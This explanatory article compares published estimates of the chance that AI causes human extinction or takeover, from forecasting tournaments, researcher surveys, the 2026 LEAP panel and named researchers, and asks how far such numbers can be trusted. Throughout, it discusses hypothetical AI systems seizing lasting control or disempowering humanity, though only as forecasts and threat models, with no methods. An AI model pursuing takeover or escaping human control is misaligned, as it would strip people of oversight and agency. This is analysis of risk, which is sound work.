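People often call such a number "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe, so two people who give the same number may be predicting different things.

Many of the best-known figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts about AI Hadshar summarised with the Forecasting Research Institute. Katja Grace has led several surveys of AI researchers, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. The most recent figures are from LEAP, the institute's expert panel, and appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. These are the median answers:

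| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Any date | 5% |
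| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

A question about deaths would miss a takeover in which AI systems gained lasting control but left everyone alive. It would also count a disaster in which a terrorist used AI to design a disease that killed a tenth of humanity, even though no AI system had gained control. The researchers' question comes closest to measuring takeover because it includes disempowerment, but the 5% also covers extinction, and nobody can tell how much is for each.

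A few people have estimated the chance of takeover itself. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI takes over and an 11% chance that most people die as a result. On his figures, most people would survive half of all takeovers, so a question about mass deaths would not count those cases. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

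### Why the tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters', but only 29 AI experts answered that question. For extinction by 2030, the experts gave 0.02% and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%, or one in a million.

Participants argued about how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed to people living in very remote places, as RAND's team later did, and added that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Others answered that AI systems might need to succeed only once. Participants also disagreed about whether people would let AI run critical systems.

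*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

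Part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may come from who was in each group. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so the two groups seem to disagree about how fragile civilisation is as well as about AI.

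They also disagreed about timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070:

| | AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | Extinction by 2100, given AGI | Extinction by 2200, given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' on the first question and just over twice on the last. The comparison is rough because the questions that assumed AGI were about extinction from any cause.

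*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking. When they considered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population through misuse of AI, the worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics mostly thought a disaster was very unlikely this century, but they did not rule one out later.

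Some evidence favours the lower numbers. In both groups, the forecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction: 0.088% among the top superforecasters and 0.24% among the top experts, of whom there were only five. Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small community and may simply know one another's opinions. Superforecasters also badly underestimated later AI progress, and they made these forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Their own answers suggest that they would have given a higher figure if they had expected AGI sooner, perhaps nearer 1% than 0.4%.

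### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace's team asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely extremely bad outcomes were. The median answer was 5% each time, except on one version of the question, where it was 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that the answers suggest they are not. But both surveys can be right, because a researcher can worry most about something else and still take the existential threat seriously.

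Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That policy view is compatible with a wide range of estimates of how likely a takeover is. A researcher who put the chance at 2% could easily think that was far too high to accept.

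### The expert panel in 2026

The LEAP forecasts date from May and June 2026, so they reflect much more AI progress than the tournament's. The panel considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The estimates for 2100 were five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

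Neither scenario fits 2026 very well. AI systems that solve open problems in mathematics are already more than assistants, but robots are far worse than the best human workers at most physical tasks.

If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of any global catastrophe this century to AI. Some panellists gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act in time. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, so they do not dismiss every danger from AI.

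### How many people say zero

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that 163 people in the tournament estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Even without the zeros and the most extreme tenth of the other answers, the estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

A zero can mean "very unlikely" rather than "impossible". Ten people also gave zero for extinction through nuclear war, and nine gave zero for natural causes such as asteroids. An asteroid helped to wipe out most of the dinosaurs, so presumably some of those nine meant that the chance was negligible.

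Answers of 0% were much more common in Grace's 2022 survey, where a quarter of the researchers gave a 0% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That question had no end date, so it is a closer measure than the tournament of how many experts believe "never". Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which encourages round numbers. Grace thinks many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Even if every 0% were meant literally, three-quarters of the researchers gave some chance of an extremely bad outcome.

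LEAP's published summary gives medians but not the share of zeros.

### Individual estimates

Yann LeCun's estimate is at the low end of the range. Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates puts it below 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. His reasons are that he expects developers to build in guardrails and that present systems are limited.

Joe Carlsmith gave separate probabilities for the six claims in his 2021 argument. Multiplied together, they give the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

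$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

Multiplying the first five numbers gives the chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, which is also about 5%. Modest changes to these numbers change the result considerably. If each were ten percentage points higher, the chance of disempowerment would be about 13%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be about 2%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

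Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, which is a higher estimate over a much shorter period. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) cites a BBC report that he bases this on how quickly AI is advancing. He considers the risk from current models low, so his estimate depends on future models.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%. In interviews he has often said 10 to 20%, explaining that his own estimate is higher but that he lowers it to account for colleagues who disagree. This adjustment is sensible, but it means that experts' estimates are not independent of one another. Hinton worries mainly because we know of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

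One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* argues in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not".

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The organisers had adapted their question from one to which AI researchers gave a median answer of 5%. Small changes in wording and two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are not typical.

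Grace's surveys are better protected against this problem. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them, and didn't mention risk in the invitation. About 15% took part, compared with 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't be responsible for that result. But we should also trust the number less because many respondents had barely considered the subject. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher answers.

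The wording matters too. The version that got 10% in 2023 asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The version that covered every way AI could cause such an outcome got only 5%, though it must be at least as likely. Different people, chosen at random, answered the two versions. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues more broadly that the surveys' framing exaggerates the danger.

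The effect was most striking among 912 college graduates whom the tournament's organisers surveyed separately. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organisers showed them examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

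People asked for a percentage may consider only whole numbers from 0 to 100. But people who have just read that a newborn has a 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president may give similarly small probabilities, so the lower answer isn't necessarily better. Grace knows of no other experiment that has found such a large effect. She adds that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Her argument is a fair defense of the researchers' median, but it gives no reason to trust the difference between answers such as 0.4% and 0.04%.

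### How low is 0.4%?

The superforecasters' 0.38% is a low estimate. Someone who holds it is more than 99.6% confident that AI won't cause human extinction by 2100. It is also about the chance of tossing a coin eight times and getting heads every time:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{8} = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.39\%.$$

Flipping eight heads in a row is surprising but not impossible. If 256 people each flipped a fair coin eight times, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them got all heads.

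The superforecasters' other answers show that they didn't mean "impossible" either. They put extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.0043%, so they thought AI was nearly 90 times as likely to cause it. When Hadshar's colleagues asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, they gave AI the largest share. The 0.38% also leaves out anything after 2100 and any takeover that people survive.

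### Are the numbers worth using?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a tested theory that predicts them, so forecasters are putting numbers on hunches. The surveys largely support this view. The tournament's two sides still disagreed after months of discussion, and changing the format of a question changed the public's answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

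Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but gives two reasons to collect them. First, the forecasts disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Second, a government deciding whether to regulate AI relies on some guess about the future, and it may do better with the guesses of thousands of informed people than with the unstated guess of whichever official is in charge.

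Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a minister shouldn't treat 3% like the measured risk of a flood. But if Hubinger's 10% is too poorly grounded to use, so are the superforecasters' 0.38% and LeCun's 0.01%. Without any of these estimates, we have no basis for saying that a takeover is likely or that it will never happen. Saying it will never happen means putting the probability at zero, and nobody can know that if the chance can't be estimated.
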